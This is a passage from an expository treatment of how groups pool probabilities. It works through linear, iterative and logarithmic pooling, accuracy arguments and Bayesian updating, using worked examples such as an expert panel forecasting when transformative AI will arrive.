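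The two cases are equally likely, so volunteering is worth −1 + (1 − p + p²/3) = −p(3 − p)/3 dollars on average, which is negative whenever p is above zero.

For a player who cares only about the group's total, volunteering breaks even on average. Holding back gains the group p(2 − p) dollars, because the others can then sell the ticket only when all the hats are alike. This gain rises to $1 if the others always volunteer.

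Bovens and Rabinowicz also mention a variant in which the bookmaker makes a better offer. Suppose the ticket pays only $3 and the bookmaker still gives $2 for it. A player who sees a matching pair will now gain $2 or lose $1 with equal probability, an average profit of 50 cents for anyone who is sure to get the bet. Yet it still isn't best for everyone to volunteer every time. If all three follow the same strategy and none can do better by changing it alone, p must satisfy

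1/2 − p + p²/3 = 0 for players who want to maximise their own winnings, and

p(2 − p) = 1/2 for players who want to maximise the group's.

The first group volunteers about 63% of the time and the second about 29%, although both have a credence of 1/2 and the offer is better than fair.

Bovens and Rabinowicz conclude that being willing to bet at a certain rate differs from publicly committing to it. In their example, someone has a credence of 1/2 that it will snow at noon tomorrow, and a friend offers to drive into town in the morning and buy them a $4 ticket on snow for $2. But snow at noon usually follows a cold night, when the friend's car may not start. Suppose the car starts 30% of the time before a snowy noon and 90% of the time otherwise. Asking the friend to buy the ticket then loses 60 cents on average. The probability of snow, given that the car starts, is 0.15/0.60, or 25%, so this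 person should tell the friend to pay at most $1. An observer who took that price as a measure of belief would conclude that the person's credence was 1/4.

Rowbottom has a good reply to the hats case, because its players must decide separately, without talking. Any two of them can see all three hats between them, so if they could compare what they saw, they would know whether the hats were all alike and would agree on a quotient of 0 or 1. The case is therefore a warning against inferring a group's opinion from prices its members post separately, but Rowbottom's groups do not form their opinions that way.

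The snow example is more of a problem, because a whole group can be in that position. If the panel offers to sell tickets at its agreed price of £40, the buyers may be people with better information about AI. The panel would then ask for more than £40 even if all three members had a credence of exactly 40%. The definition needs a qualification like de Finetti's, so that the agreed quotient is the one the group would accept for a small bet that is certain to go ahead, before it knows which side it will take.

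### Bargaining and deference

Discussion gives the members other reasons to misstate their views. C, whose credence is 56%, may expect the others to meet any proposal halfway and so open with 75%. A group's decision rule can have a similar effect. Bovens and Rabinowicz compare the hats case to a jury that can convict only if everyone votes guilty. If the other jurors vote according to their own impressions, one juror's vote to acquit matters only when all the others have voted guilty, and in that case their impressions are strong evidence of guilt. A juror who thinks the defendant is innocent may therefore vote guilty, and if every juror reasons this way, they could convict someone each of them privately thought innocent.

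Deference is less calculated, but if B accepts whatever the most senior member thinks, the agreed number contains nothing of what B knows. Some deference is sensible. Rowbottom imagines two people reading the same papers on global warming, one with a physics degree and the other with a record of failing science at school, and thinks both should prefer the physicist's judgement. Bovens and Rabinowicz propose stricter conditions, under which a person must defer to a group member who started from the same probabilities, reasons well, and has all the evidence that the rest of the group has. Belinda meets these conditions for Alex, but C does not meet them for A, who has made a study of power supply that C has never read. Nobody in the hats case meets them either. Before the lights go on, the players know that one of them will soon have a credence of 1/2, but they are right to stay at 3/4.

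Rowbottom could reply that a number reached through bargaining or deference is still the group's degree of belief, though perhaps not a very good one, because the group bets at it. Individuals also form credences through wishful thinking or to please other people, and these are still their credences. He claims only that groups tend to judge better under certain conditions. His example of Alice and Bob suggests one way these conditions can go unmet. Alice always follows the Democratic line and Bob the Republican one. They are equally biased, and neither thinks hard about the questions, so they are unlikely to correct each other.

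This reply preserves the definition but weakens the claim about the union of information. If C gets the panel to 50% by opening high, the extra ten points do not come from anything A, B or C knows. This is acceptable on the intersubjective reading, provided the panel's quotients are coherent, but it is a mistake on the interobjective reading. A government that wants to know what the panel's evidence supports needs the interobjective standard, and it should ask for the panel's reasons as well as its number.

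### When talks fail

Rowbottom's account does not include a pooling formula, so a group that cannot agree has no group probability. Rowbottom notes that even two people with almost the same credence may argue over a fair quotient when the stakes are high. In his most extreme example, a virus has infected every human being, and two scientists must choose between two treatments. The first will cure everyone if a hypothesis is true and kill everyone if it is false. The second will cure between 70% and 90% of people either way. One scientist is certain of the hypothesis and the other is almost certain.

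Suppose the second scientist's credence is 98%, and both think that saving most people is 99% as good as saving everyone, with extinction counted as zero. Then the first scientist should choose the first treatment, and the second scientist should choose the second. Averaging their credences doesn't help them choose, because at 99% the two treatments are equal in value.

One reply is that some groups have no collective opinion. A committee has no position until it adopts one, and publishing one in its name based on its members' views would be misleading. This is a fair account of what a group believes, but it doesn't help a government that has to decide by Friday whether to spend £30 million.

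A better reply is that members who cannot agree on a number may still agree on a procedure. Before their discussion, A, B and C could agree to bet at the average of their final credences if they still differ. With credences of 25%, 42% and 56%, the average is 41%, which counts as an agreed quotient because all three accepted the rule that produced it. They would still have to choose the rule, and in his account Rowbottom does not say whether they should average their probabilities, average their log odds or do something else.

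## Linear pooling, or averaging the probabilities

The simplest rule that A, B and C could have agreed on is to average their probabilities. Before their discussion, this gives (2% + 20% + 80%)/3, or 34%. A panel that trusts some members more than others can give them more weight. In general, the linear pool of the probabilities p₁, …, pₙ is

w₁p₁ + … + wₙpₙ,

where no weight is negative and the weights add up to 1. With a weight of one half on A and one quarter on each of the others, the panel's probability is 26%. With all the weight on C it is 80%, and C is then a dictator, in the jargon of the field. Dietrich and List trace the rule to a paper that the statistician Mervyn Stone published in 1961, and perhaps as far back as Laplace.

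### Why at least three outcomes

Aczél and Wagner (1980) and McConway (1981) showed that linear pooling is the only rule that satisfies both eventwise independence and unanimity preservation. Eventwise independence means that the group's probability for an event depends only on the members' probabilities for that event. Unanimity preservation means that if all members have the same probabilities, the group adopts them. The theorem requires at least three possible outcomes.

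Suppose the panel divides the future into three periods in which transformative AI might arrive. The figures for the later periods are invented.

| | By the end of 2035 | 2036 to 2050 | Later or never |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2% | 18% | 80% |
| B | 20% | 50% | 30% |
| C | 80% | 15% | 5% |
| Median | 20% | 18% | 30% |
| Average | 34% | 27.7% | 38.3% |

If the panel cares only whether transformative AI arrives by the end of 2035, the median works as well as the average. It gives 20% for and 80% against, and it has both properties. But with three periods, the medians add up to only 68%. Dividing each median by 0.68 would raise the figure for 2035 to 29%, but that figure would depend on how the experts divide up the years after 2035, which violates eventwise independence.

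The proof generalises this example. Let D(x) be the group's probability for an event to which the experts give the list of probabilities x. Unanimity preservation ensures that the same function D applies to every event. If two events cannot both happen, and the experts give them the lists x and y, the addition rule requires that

D(x + y) = D(x) + D(y).

The only functions that satisfy this equation and never go below zero are weighted sums, and unanimity preservation makes the weights add up to 1. With just two outcomes, y has to be 1 − x, so the equation reduces to D(x) + D(1 − x) = 1. The median satisfies this, and Lehrer and Wagner (1983) note in *Probability Amalgamation and the Independence Issue* that a wide variety of nonlinear rules are possible. The theorem therefore gives the panel no reason to prefer 34% to 20% unless the panel also wants probabilities for other dates.

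The theorem also rules out using different weights for different events. If the panel trusted C alone about the years to 2035 and A alone about the years after 2050, it would give 80% to both periods. Dietrich and List regret this, because an expert should ideally have more influence within their own field.

The case for eventwise independence is mainly practical. A panel can settle one question at a time, and nobody can change its answer to one question by adding others to the agenda. The property is less attractive for artificial combinations of events such as "snow or wind", where it seems odd to ignore what the members think about snow and about wind separately.

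### Experts who weight one another

The theorem leaves the choice of weights open. In the 1970s, the statistician Morris DeGroot and the philosopher Keith Lehrer proposed that the experts could supply the weights themselves. Each expert divides a total weight of 1 among the members of the group, including themselves, replaces their own probability with the resulting average, and then does the same with the new probabilities. *On Reaching a Consensus Using Degroot's Iterative Pooling* motivates this process on the grounds that experts who learn one another's opinions and respect one another's skills will probably revise their own opinions, and that this can continue indefinitely.

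Suppose A gives C a weight of 0.3 and keeps 0.7, while C gives A a weight of 0.1 and keeps 0.9. After one round, A's probability is 0.7 × 2% + 0.3 × 80%, or 25.4%, and C's is 0.1 × 2% + 0.9 × 80%, or 72.2%.

| Round | A | C | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 2% | 80% | 78 points |
| 1 | 25.4% | 72.2% | 46.8 |
| 2 | 39.4% | 67.5% | 28.1 |
| 3 | 47.9% | 64.7% | 16.8 |
| 10 | 60.1% | 60.6% | 0.5 |
| Limit | 60.5% | 60.5% | 0 |

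Each round multiplies the gap by 1 − 0.3 − 0.1, or 0.6. The limit is a linear pool of the original probabilities. If A gives C a weight of a, and C gives A a weight of c, then A's final weight is c/(a + c) and C's is a/(a + c). Here these are 25% and 75%. According to MIT OpenCourseWare's lecture on the model, a person's influence on the final number in larger groups is their "eigenvector centrality" in the table of weights, which is high for people whom other influential people trust.

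Under this formula, an expert gains influence by giving less weight to other experts' forecasts. If C cuts the weight on A from 0.1 to 0.01, the limit rises to 77.5%. If C gives A no weight, A's forecast moves to 80%.

Lehrer defended the procedure on grounds of consistency, arguing that an expert who refuses to average in effect gives everyone else a weight of zero, which is dogmatic. Martini, Sprenger and Colyvan (2012), in *Resolving Disagreement Through Mutual Respect*, reply that this binds only people who have already accepted the model. They see some force in the idea that it is uncomfortable to trust someone's judgement and still disagree with them. But once A has taken C's opinion into account, it is hard to see why A should do so again. In the second round, A learns only that C's opinion has moved towards A's, which is not new evidence about AI. Martini and colleagues think the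 model is better suited to matters of taste. When friends choose a restaurant, the weights can represent how much each person cares about the others' wishes, and a friend who won't compromise may simply want Thai food more.

The result also differs from the consensus that A, B and C negotiated in the last section, where they changed their minds because of one another's evidence. In repeated averaging, A moves because of C's reputation, and neither needs to give a reason. The procedure can never take the group outside the range of its original opinions, however strong the members' combined evidence is. But it ends with everyone holding the same credence, whereas the panel that agreed on 40% still privately disagreed. Martini and colleagues expect a true consensus to be more stable than a compromise, which dissatisfied members may reopen. This advantage depends on the experts coming to believe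 the final number.

Their deeper complaint is that nobody has said what the weights mean. Without an interpretation, there is no reason to combine the opinions with an arithmetic average rather than a geometric one. Romeijn (2020), in *An Interpretation of Weights in Linear Opinion Pooling*, proposes an interpretation for the case of two people. He treats one person's averaging as a Bayesian update on the other's opinion, and works out what the first person must believe about the second for the average to equal the updated probability.

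Suppose B, whose credence is 20%, imagines that C is nearly certain one way or the other and has to answer yes or no. B thinks C would say yes with probability 68% if transformative AI arrives in time, and with probability 8% if it doesn't. B should give C a weight of 0.6, the difference between these probabilities. On hearing C's actual credence of 80%, B should move to 0.6 × 80% + 0.4 × 20%, or 56%.

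This lets us find someone's weights by asking two questions about error rates. It also reveals the assumption that, before hearing C's credence, B expects it to equal B's own on average. Otherwise B would have a reason to change its credence before C says anything. This assumption fails if B already knows that C is an optimist about AI.

### Pettigrew's accuracy argument

In *On the accuracy of group credences*, Pettigrew defends linear pooling without relying on eventwise independence or on any interpretation of the weights. He assumes that a group's credences, like a person's, are better the more accurate they are, and that the members agree on a continuous, strictly proper score of accuracy. He also assumes that a group should not adopt a set of credences if every member expects the same alternative to be more accurate.

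He then proves that if a group's opinion is not a linear pool of its members' opinions, there is a linear pool that every member expects to be more accurate. He also proves that for any alternative to a linear pool, at least one member expects the alternative to be less accurate than the pool.

Under the quadratic score, each member wants the squared distance between the group's probability and their own to be as small as possible. If the panel moved from 90% to 80%, this distance would fall from 0.77 to 0.61 for A, from 0.49 to 0.36 for B, and from 0.01 to zero for C, so all three would welcome the change. C would object to any further move below 80%.

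But every number from 2% to 80% is a linear pool of the three credences for some choice of weights. On a single yes-or-no question, the argument rules out only numbers below the lowest credence or above the highest. It gives no reason to prefer the equal-weight average of 34% to the median of 20%.

The argument rules out more when there are more outcomes. In *Opinion Pooling*, Elkin and Pettigrew (2025) describe two people, Bill and Sue. Bill gives a probability of 25% to a biased coin landing heads and 70% to rain, and Sue gives 60% and 40%. Both think the coin toss and the weather are independent, so each multiplies their two probabilities to get the probability of both heads and rain.

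| | Heads and rain | Tails and rain | Heads and dry | Tails and dry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bill | 17.5% | 52.5% | 7.5% | 22.5% |
| Sue | 24% | 16% | 36% | 24% |
| Average | 20.75% | 34.25% | 21.75% | 23.25% |
| Independent | 23.375% | 31.625% | 19.125% | 25.875% |

The last row multiplies the averages for heads (42.5%) and rain (55%) as Bill and Sue would. The result is not a linear pool for any choice of weights. Its squared distance is 0.0617 from Bill's opinion and 0.0533 from Sue's. A linear pool with a weight of 48% on Bill and 52% on Sue reduces these distances to 0.0592 and 0.0504, so Bill and Sue both expect it to be slightly more accurate.

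The same geometry holds in general. The linear pools of several opinions fill the shape that has those opinions as its corners. Moving from any point outside the shape to the nearest point in it brings you closer to every corner.

Pettigrew applies his unanimity principle only to judgements about which group credence is better, because he acknowledges that the group credence need not match every judgement the members share. For example, A, B and C all agree that the probability is not 34%, but this is no objection to 34% as a group credence. A similar principle applies to decisions. If the members share the same values and all expect one policy to do better than another, a group that averages their probabilities will also prefer that policy, because its expected value for each policy is the average of theirs. A group that votes on yes-or-no beliefs can end up preferring a policy that every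 member thinks is worse. Suppose three policymakers would each support a plan if three claims were all true and oppose it otherwise, and each rejects a different claim. A majority accepts each claim, so a group that adopts the majority's beliefs will support the plan even though all three members oppose it.

He also considers Sarah Moss's argument that a group should choose the credence with the highest total expected accuracy. He replies that this method already averages the members' judgements of accuracy, so someone who doubts that probabilities should be averaged can doubt this too. His own argument avoids the problem, but it applies only to a group credence that summarises the members' present opinions, not to one that combines their evidence.

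For someone who instead consults experts to form their own opinion, Elkin and Pettigrew note that the equal-weight average is the only rule guaranteed to have a smaller squared error than the experts have on average. It is the only such rule when the quantity could be any number, such as the weight of a prize marrow. When the truth can only be 0 or 1, other rules can have the same advantage, as the range of 27% to 47% for A, B and C showed.

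Averaging can also break the rules of probability when someone trusts both experts. Suppose an official with no opinion about a housing project would adopt either expert's probability after hearing only that expert, and the average after hearing both. If the first expert says 20%, the official must expect the second to say 20% on average. Otherwise the official would expect to move away from 20% after hearing the second expert, and should have done so already. The same is true if the second expert speaks first. Each expert's probability must therefore be the best prediction of the other's, which is possible only if the official is sure that they will agree.

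### The loss of independence

Bill and Sue both think that the coin tells them nothing about the weather, but the average of their opinions implies that it does. The pooled probability of heads and rain is 20.75%, while 42.5% × 55% is about 23.4%. For two experts with weights w and 1 − w, who both think that events X and Y are independent, the discrepancy is

w(1 − w)(x₁ − x₂)(y₁ − y₂),

where x₁ and x₂ are their probabilities for X, and y₁ and y₂ are their probabilities for Y. It is zero only if one expert has all the weight or the two agree about at least one of the events.

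Elkin and Pettigrew show how the discrepancy could cost Bill and Sue money. A bookmaker buys four tickets from them, one for each combination of coin and weather, and each ticket pays $1,000 if its combination occurs. Bill and Sue sell two of the tickets at the pooled price and the other two at the price they get by multiplying the pooled probabilities. The bookmaker pays $947.50 in total and is certain to collect $1,000.

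Pettigrew rejected a similar argument by Elkin and Gregory Wheeler in his 2016 paper, because a group that pools linearly has no reason to accept the multiplied prices. He is right about the bets, since the average of coherent probabilities is itself coherent. Bill and Sue therefore avoid a sure loss if they use the pooled prices for everything. They face one only if they adopt the average and also insist on independence.

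Lehrer and Wagner question whether a group should preserve independence that its members agree on, since independence is often an accident of arithmetic. Suppose someone gives three racehorses chances of 4/9, 2/9 and 1/9, and the rest of the field 2/9. The events "the first or second horse wins" and "the second or third horse wins" then have probabilities of 2/3 and 1/3. Both happen only if the second horse wins, which has a probability of 2/9. This is the product of 2/3 and 1/3, so the events are independent, but nobody would care about preserving that. Lehrer and Wagner add that if a group's rule satisfies eventwise independence, respects agreement that an event has zero probability, and preserves every agreed case of independence among three or more outcomes, it must have a dictator.

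Bill and Sue have good reason to think that the coin does not affect the weather, so their agreement is not an accident of this kind. Pettigrew answers that credences about two events can be linked even when neither event affects the other. Suppose a coin has either a 10% or a 90% chance of landing heads on each toss, and someone thinks the two biases equally likely. They know that one toss does not affect the next, but if the first lands heads, their credence in heads on the second rises from 50% to 82%, because they have learned about the bias. In the same way, Bill and Sue's pooled credences can link the coin and the weather without implying that one affects the other.

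### Learning, and changing the weights

The other standard objection is about new evidence. Suppose A, B and C learn of a result that is four times as likely if transformative AI arrives by the end of 2035 as if it doesn't. By Bayes' rule, each multiplies their odds by four.

| | Before | After | Revised weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2% | 7.5% | 17.5% |
| B | 20% | 50% | 26.4% |
| C | 80% | 94.1% | 56.1% |
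| Equal-weight average | 34% | 50.6% | |

If the experts update first and then average, the panel's probability is 50.6%. If the panel averages first and then updates, its odds go from 34/66 to 136/66, which is a probability of 67.3%. If the preparations that would save £100 million cost £60 million, they are worth buying at 67.3% but not at 50.6%, though the opinions and the evidence are the same. Albert Madansky proved in 1964 that, with fixed weights, the order matters except in special cases, such as when one expert has all the weight or the experts all thought the evidence equally likely. Logarithmic pooling gives the same result in either order, a property called external Bayesianity.

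Pettigrew replies that the weights should not stay fixed. He adopts Howard Raiffa's rule, which multiplies each expert's weight by the probability that expert had given to the evidence, then rescales the weights to add up to 1. Suppose the result had an 80% chance of occurring if the AI will arrive in time and a 20% chance otherwise. A then gave it a probability of 21.2%, B 32% and C 68%. If the weights start out equal, the rule changes them to those in the last column. The updated credences then average 67.3%, the same as if the panel had averaged first and updated afterward.

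Elkin and Pettigrew find this natural. If two equally good judges of horses disagree about whether Sugar won yesterday's race, and the newspaper reports that she did, the judge who was more confident that she had won now has the better record.

Julia Staffel objects that the change in weights can be far too large. Two pollsters, Nate and Ann, have been equally accurate throughout their careers and have equal weights. Ann then gives 80% to a claim that turns out to be true, and Nate gives it 20%. Under Raiffa's rule, Ann's weight rises to 80% and Nate's falls to 20%. If Ann now gives 90% to another claim and Nate gives it 10%, the group's credence is 74%, so Nate's doubts have little effect.

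Pettigrew accepts that this is counterintuitive but points out that it is easy to reverse. If Nate next gives 80% to a true proposition and Ann gives it 20%, their weights are equal again. He also compares the pollsters to a coin that has either a 20% or an 80% chance of landing heads. After 500 heads and 500 tails, someone who began by giving each bias 50% still does, and one more head raises their probability for the higher bias to 80%.

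The coin comparison works only if each weight behaves like the probability that that expert's forecasts are exactly right. The coin must have one of the two biases, but Nate and Ann could both be moderately good forecasters. If the weights measured general skill, they would be based on two long careers, and one forecast should barely change them. Pettigrew suggests that the weights may reflect expertise or reliability, but his accuracy argument does not depend on what they mean, so it cannot show which kind of revision is reasonable.

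Suppose the coin lands heads. Sue had given heads a probability of 60% and Bill 25%, so Raiffa's rule raises her weight from 50% to about 71%. Since she thinks rain less likely than Bill does, the group's probability of rain falls from 55% to 49%. This change is reasonable if being right about the coin suggests that Sue is a better forecaster in general. If she only knows more about coins, her weight should rise for the coin and stay the same for the weather, but a linear pool has to use the same weights for both.

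## Logarithmic pooling, or averaging the log odds

When A, B and C averaged their probabilities, their combined forecast after new evidence depended on whether they pooled before or after learning it. The logarithmic pool, which averages the logarithms of the experts' odds, avoids this problem. For A, B and C it gives 21.5%, compared with 34% from the linear pool.

### The formula

Take any list of outcomes of which exactly one must happen. If the experts give an outcome the probabilities p₁, …, pₙ, the logarithmic pool gives it

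c × p₁^w₁ × … × pₙ^wₙ,

where no weight is negative, the weights add up to 1, and c is whatever number makes the pooled probabilities of all the outcomes add up to 1. With equal weights, the product is the geometric mean of the probabilities.

In an example from Neyman's *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024), one expert gives probabilities of 60%, 36% and 4% to a sunny, cloudy or rainy day, and another gives 75%, 5% and 20%. These are in the ratios 15:9:1 and 15:1:4. The geometric means of the corresponding terms are 15, 3 and 2, which scale to pooled probabilities of 75%, 15% and 10%.

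On a yes-or-no question, c cancels when we divide the pooled probability of "yes" by that of "no". If the experts' odds are o₁, …, oₙ, the pooled odds are

o₁^w₁ × … × oₙ^wₙ,

and their logarithm is w₁ ln o₁ + … + wₙ ln oₙ. The pool is therefore the geometric mean of the odds, or equivalently the average of the log odds. The odds given by A, B and C are 1/49, 1/4 and 4. They multiply to 1/49, whose cube root is about 0.273, and odds of 0.273 are a probability of 21.5%.

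| | A | B | C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 2% | 20% | 80% | 34% |
| Log odds | −3.89 | −1.39 | 1.39 | −1.30 |

B and C cancel out exactly, because 20% and 80% are equally far from 50%. A's forecast alone pulls the panel below 50%. B is 18 percentage points from A and 60 from C, but in log odds the two gaps are nearly the same, at 2.5 and 2.8.

Neyman uses this scale because log odds measure evidence. By Bayes' rule, a result that is four times as likely if the event happens as if it doesn't adds ln 4, or 1.39, to a person's log odds, whatever their starting probability. Moving from B's 20% to A's 2% takes evidence about 12 times as likely if transformative AI does not arrive in time as if it does, while moving from 20% to 80% takes evidence 16 times as likely if it does arrive in time. If the experts all started from the same probability, the pool is what a forecaster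 who also started there would believe after seeing evidence of average strength. If the experts have separate evidence, there may be a reason to add it up rather than average it.

### Pooling before or after the evidence

Suppose all the experts learn something that is L times as likely if the event happens as if it doesn't. Each multiplies their odds by L, and pooling the new odds gives

(Lo₁)^w₁ × … × (Loₙ)^wₙ = L^(w₁ + … + wₙ) × o₁^w₁ × … × oₙ^wₙ.

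Because the weights add up to 1, the right-hand side is L times the old pooled odds. The group would get the same result by pooling first and updating afterwards.

In the last section's example, L was 4. If the experts update first, A's odds become 4/49, B's become 1 and C's become 16. The product of these odds is 64/49, and its cube root is 1.093, which is a probability of 52.2%. If the panel pools first, its odds go from 0.273 to 4 × 0.273, which is also 1.093. The linear pool with fixed weights gave 50.6% when the experts updated first and 67.3% when they pooled first.

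Madansky called this property external Bayesianity. In RAND's *Externally Bayesian Groups*, he proposed that a group's decisions should look to an outsider like those of one Bayesian. *Conditionally externally Bayesian pooling operators in chain graphs* (Faria and Smith, 1997) cites Raiffa's observation that when the order of pooling and updating matters, members can try to gain influence by insisting that the group pool their opinions before an experiment's result comes in. C would have a motive to do this if the panel used the linear pool. An externally Bayesian rule removes that motive, and members who have agreed on one don't need to meet again when new data arrive.

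The median also has this property on a yes-or-no question. Multiplying everyone's odds by four does not change who is in the middle, so B's forecast is the median both before the evidence, at 20%, and after it, at 50%.

Fewer formulas are externally Bayesian when the question has more possible answers. Genest (1984), in *A Characterization Theorem for Externally Bayesian Groups*, proved that the logarithmic pool is the only one under certain conditions. As Faria and Smith explain them, the unknown quantity must vary continuously, no member may be a dictator, and the group's probability density at each value must, apart from rescaling, depend only on the members' densities at that value, through the same function at every value.

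Genest, McConway and Schervish (1986), in *Characterization of Externally Bayesian Pooling Operators*, cover a wider class of formulas, in which the function may vary from value to value. A group may then multiply the pool at each value by a factor fixed for that value, and may give some members negative weights, as long as all the weights add up to 1. A panel that always doubled its pooled odds of early arrival would still get the same answer in either order. This result requires at least four possible outcomes, so it does not cover the question that A, B and C are answering. Faria and Smith also find it rather arbitrary for the group's density at a value to depend only on the members' densities at that value, particularly when the group is forecasting several quantities at once.

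Dennis Lindley, like Pettigrew, objected to fixed weights. But changing the weights brings back the problem of order. If A, B and C revised their weights by Raiffa's rule, as they did for the linear pool, the logarithmic pool would give 75% after the evidence instead of 52.2%. Faria and Smith propose a partial remedy for groups that agree on which variables influence which. Such a group can use different weights for different variables and let the weights for one variable depend on what it has observed about other variables.

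### Losing money over time

Russell, Hawthorne and Buchak (2014), in *Groupthink*, argue that a group must update by Bayes' rule because otherwise someone can exploit it. In their example, the board of Acme Corp is split into two equal blocs, and all its members care only about the company's profits. One bloc gives an anvil factory a 2/3 chance of success and a balloon factory a 1/3 chance, and the other bloc gives the reverse. Everyone thinks the two factories' successes are independent, and the board bets at the average of its members' probabilities.

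A stockbroker offers the board a ticket for $20,000 that pays $37,000 if exactly one factory succeeds. Both blocs give this a probability of 5/9, which makes the ticket worth about $20,560, so the board buys it. A year later the anvil factory fails. The stockbroker now offers a ticket for $18,000 that pays $37,000 if the balloon factory fails too. The blocs give this probabilities of 2/3 and 1/3, which average to 1/2, so the ticket seems to be worth $18,500 and the board buys it too. It has now paid $38,000 for two tickets, exactly one of which will pay $37,000. If the anvil factory had succeeded, the stockbroker would have sold the board a ticket on the balloon factory's success, with the same result.

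The logarithmic pool protects the board by making it refuse the first ticket.

| | Both succeed | Only anvils | Only balloons | Both fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pro-anvil bloc | 2/9 | 4/9 | 1/9 | 2/9 |
| Pro-balloon bloc | 2/9 | 1/9 | 4/9 | 2/9 |
| Logarithmic pool | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 |

The board now gives a probability of 1/2 to exactly one factory succeeding, so it values the ticket at only $18,500. The board therefore turns down a bet that every member thinks is good.

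The pooled probabilities also keep the two factories independent. Logarithmic pooling does the same for Bill and Sue's coin and weather, which the linear pool made dependent. It gives 41.4% to heads, 55.5% to rain and 23.0% to both, which is the product of the two. Russell and colleagues cite a proof by Genest and Carl Wagner that logarithmic pooling always preserves independence when there are at most four outcomes, but not always when there are more.

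Acme has one bank account and a board that meets, so a sure loss is a real fault in its policy, but the board could also avoid the loss by keeping the linear pool and revising the weights by Raiffa's rule. The pro-balloon bloc had given the anvil factory's failure a probability of 2/3 and the other bloc 1/3, so these become the blocs' weights. The pooled probability that the balloon factory fails is then 4/9, which makes the second ticket worth about $16,440. The board buys the first ticket, which everyone likes, and refuses the second. Russell and colleagues exclude this policy by assuming that the group's probabilities are a fixed function of its members' current ones. The case for the logarithmic pool depends heavily on this assumption, since a board that keeps a record of its members' past forecasts can follow Bayes' rule without the logarithmic pool.

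If the group does use a fixed function, that function cannot always treat the experts alike, treat the outcomes alike, keep the probabilities on which the experts agree, and give the same result whether the experts or the group update by Bayes' rule. Suppose two experts give three outcomes the probabilities (1/7, 4/7, 2/7) and (4/7, 1/7, 2/7). Equal treatment gives the first two outcomes the same group probability, and keeping the agreed 2/7 for the third makes that probability 5/14. Now both experts learn that the first outcome is false. Their probabilities for the other two become (2/3, 1/3) and (1/3, 2/3), so equal treatment gives each of these outcomes a group probability of 1/2. But updating the group's original 5/14 and 2/7 by Bayes' rule gives 5/9 and 4/9. The logarithmic pool gives each of the three outcomes 1/3 at the start, so it does not keep the agreed 2/7.

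Russell and colleagues also prove that only weighted geometric rules follow Bayes' rule, treat all outcomes alike and change continuously with the members' opinions. Learning that one of two outcomes must be true leaves the ratio of an expert's probabilities for them unchanged. The group's ratio for those two outcomes can therefore depend only on the experts' ratios, through some function F that is the same for every pair. With three outcomes, the ratio of the first to the third is the ratio of the first to the second times the ratio of the second to the third. If r and s are the lists of the experts' ratios for these two pairs, then

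F(r × s) = F(r) × F(s).

The continuous solutions here are products of powers, whereas the corresponding equation for linear pooling had plus signs and its solutions were weighted sums. If the group must also adopt its members' probabilities whenever they agree on all of them, the exponents add up to 1.

Without continuity, other rules qualify. For example, a group could pick some probabilities at the outset and change them only by ruling out whatever all its members have ruled out. It would always follow Bayes' rule, but its probabilities would stay the same even if every member's credence in an outcome rose from 10% to 90%.

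### Six kinds of Bayesian group

Dietrich, in *A theory of Bayesian groups*, adds some missing conditions to this theorem. For example, the weights cannot all be zero, because the pool would then give every outcome the same probability whatever the members had learned. He also distinguishes six kinds of Bayesian group, according to who learns the information the group has to respond to (every member, only one, or any number) and whether the group has a probability for that information. A group that has probabilities only for tomorrow's weather, for instance, has none for the event that the radio will forecast rain. The table gives the rules open to each kind of group when there are at least three outcomes, assuming that a group whose members all think the outcomes equally likely thinks so too, and (for most of the cells) that the rule is continuous.

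| | Everyone learns it | One member learns it | Any number may learn it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The group has a probability for the information | Geometric, with at least one positive weight | Geometric, with all weights positive | Geometric, with all weights positive |
| It does not | Geometric, with weights that add up to 1 | Geometric, with every weight equal to 1 | No rule |

In the top row, the information rules out some outcomes and leaves the ratios between the others unchanged. Zero raised to any positive power is still zero, so the total of the weights does not matter. But any member who may be the only one to learn something needs a positive weight, or the group would ignore what that member learned.

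The total weight matters in the bottom row. Suppose only C sees the result that is four times as likely if transformative AI arrives by the end of 2035. C's odds rise from 4 to 16, but with a weight of one third, the panel's probability rises only from 21.5% to 30.3%. C needs a weight of 1 for the panel to respond as a single Bayesian would, and so do A and B, in case they are the ones who learn something. Multiplying the experts' probabilities in this way is called multiplicative pooling. But if all three see the same result, a multiplicative pool counts it three times and multiplies the panel's odds by 64. No rule can handle both cases, so the last cell has no rule.

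The conflict arises only because the group lacks a probability for the information, so Dietrich does not conclude that groups cannot be rational. A panel with probabilities for every possible test result would belong in the top row. Real panels seldom do, because it is hard to agree on probabilities for more than a few events. A panel in the bottom row needs to know how its members' evidence overlaps before it can choose its weights.

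### One expert's veto

A's influence on the logarithmic pool has no limit. The table shows what happens as A becomes more confident that transformative AI will not arrive in time, while B stays at 20% and C at 80%.

| A's probability | Logarithmic pool | Linear pool |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 21.5% | 34.0% |
| 0.2% | 11.2% | 33.4% |
| 0.02% | 5.5% | 33.3% |
| 0.0001% | 1.0% | 33.3% |
| 0 | 0 | 33.3% |

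If A's probability is zero, A has a veto, and the panel's probability is zero whatever B and C think. Later evidence cannot raise it, because multiplying odds of zero by four still gives zero. But if C were certain that the AI would arrive in time, A and C would together have ruled out both outcomes, and the pool would be undefined.

Defenders reply that a rational person gives a probability of zero only to something their evidence excludes. Dietrich argues that a member who is certain presumably has conclusive evidence or arguments, so the group has a reason to be certain too. The veto also follows from Bayes' rule if the group must respond to what a single member learns, since a member who learns that an outcome is false gives it zero. Dietrich also proves that if a rule must work even for groups whose members have ruled out every outcome between them, it can be Bayesian only if it relies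 on one member alone. For four of his six kinds of group, even relying on one member does not make the rule Bayesian.

This is a good defence of the veto for ideal reasoners, but people also report zero because they round down or are overconfident. A panel can guard against such zeros by capping forecasts, but its answer then depends on the cap. If it treats every forecast below 1% as 1%, the pooled forecast is 17.8% when A reports zero. With a cap of 0.1%, it is 9.1%. The cap also breaks external Bayesianity, because an expert's forecast no longer responds fully to new evidence when it is held at the cap.

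### How the outcomes are divided

The logarithmic pool also depends on how finely the group divides the possibilities. Suppose two other experts, E and F, give probabilities for three periods in which transformative AI might arrive.

| | Before 2030 | 2030 to 2050 | Later or never |
|---|---|---|---|
| E | 50% | 40% | 10% |
| F | 5% | 25% | 70% |
| Geometric mean | 15.8% | 31.6% | 26.5% |
| Logarithmic pool | 21.4% | 42.8% | 35.8% |
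| Linear pool | 27.5% | 32.5% | 40.0% |

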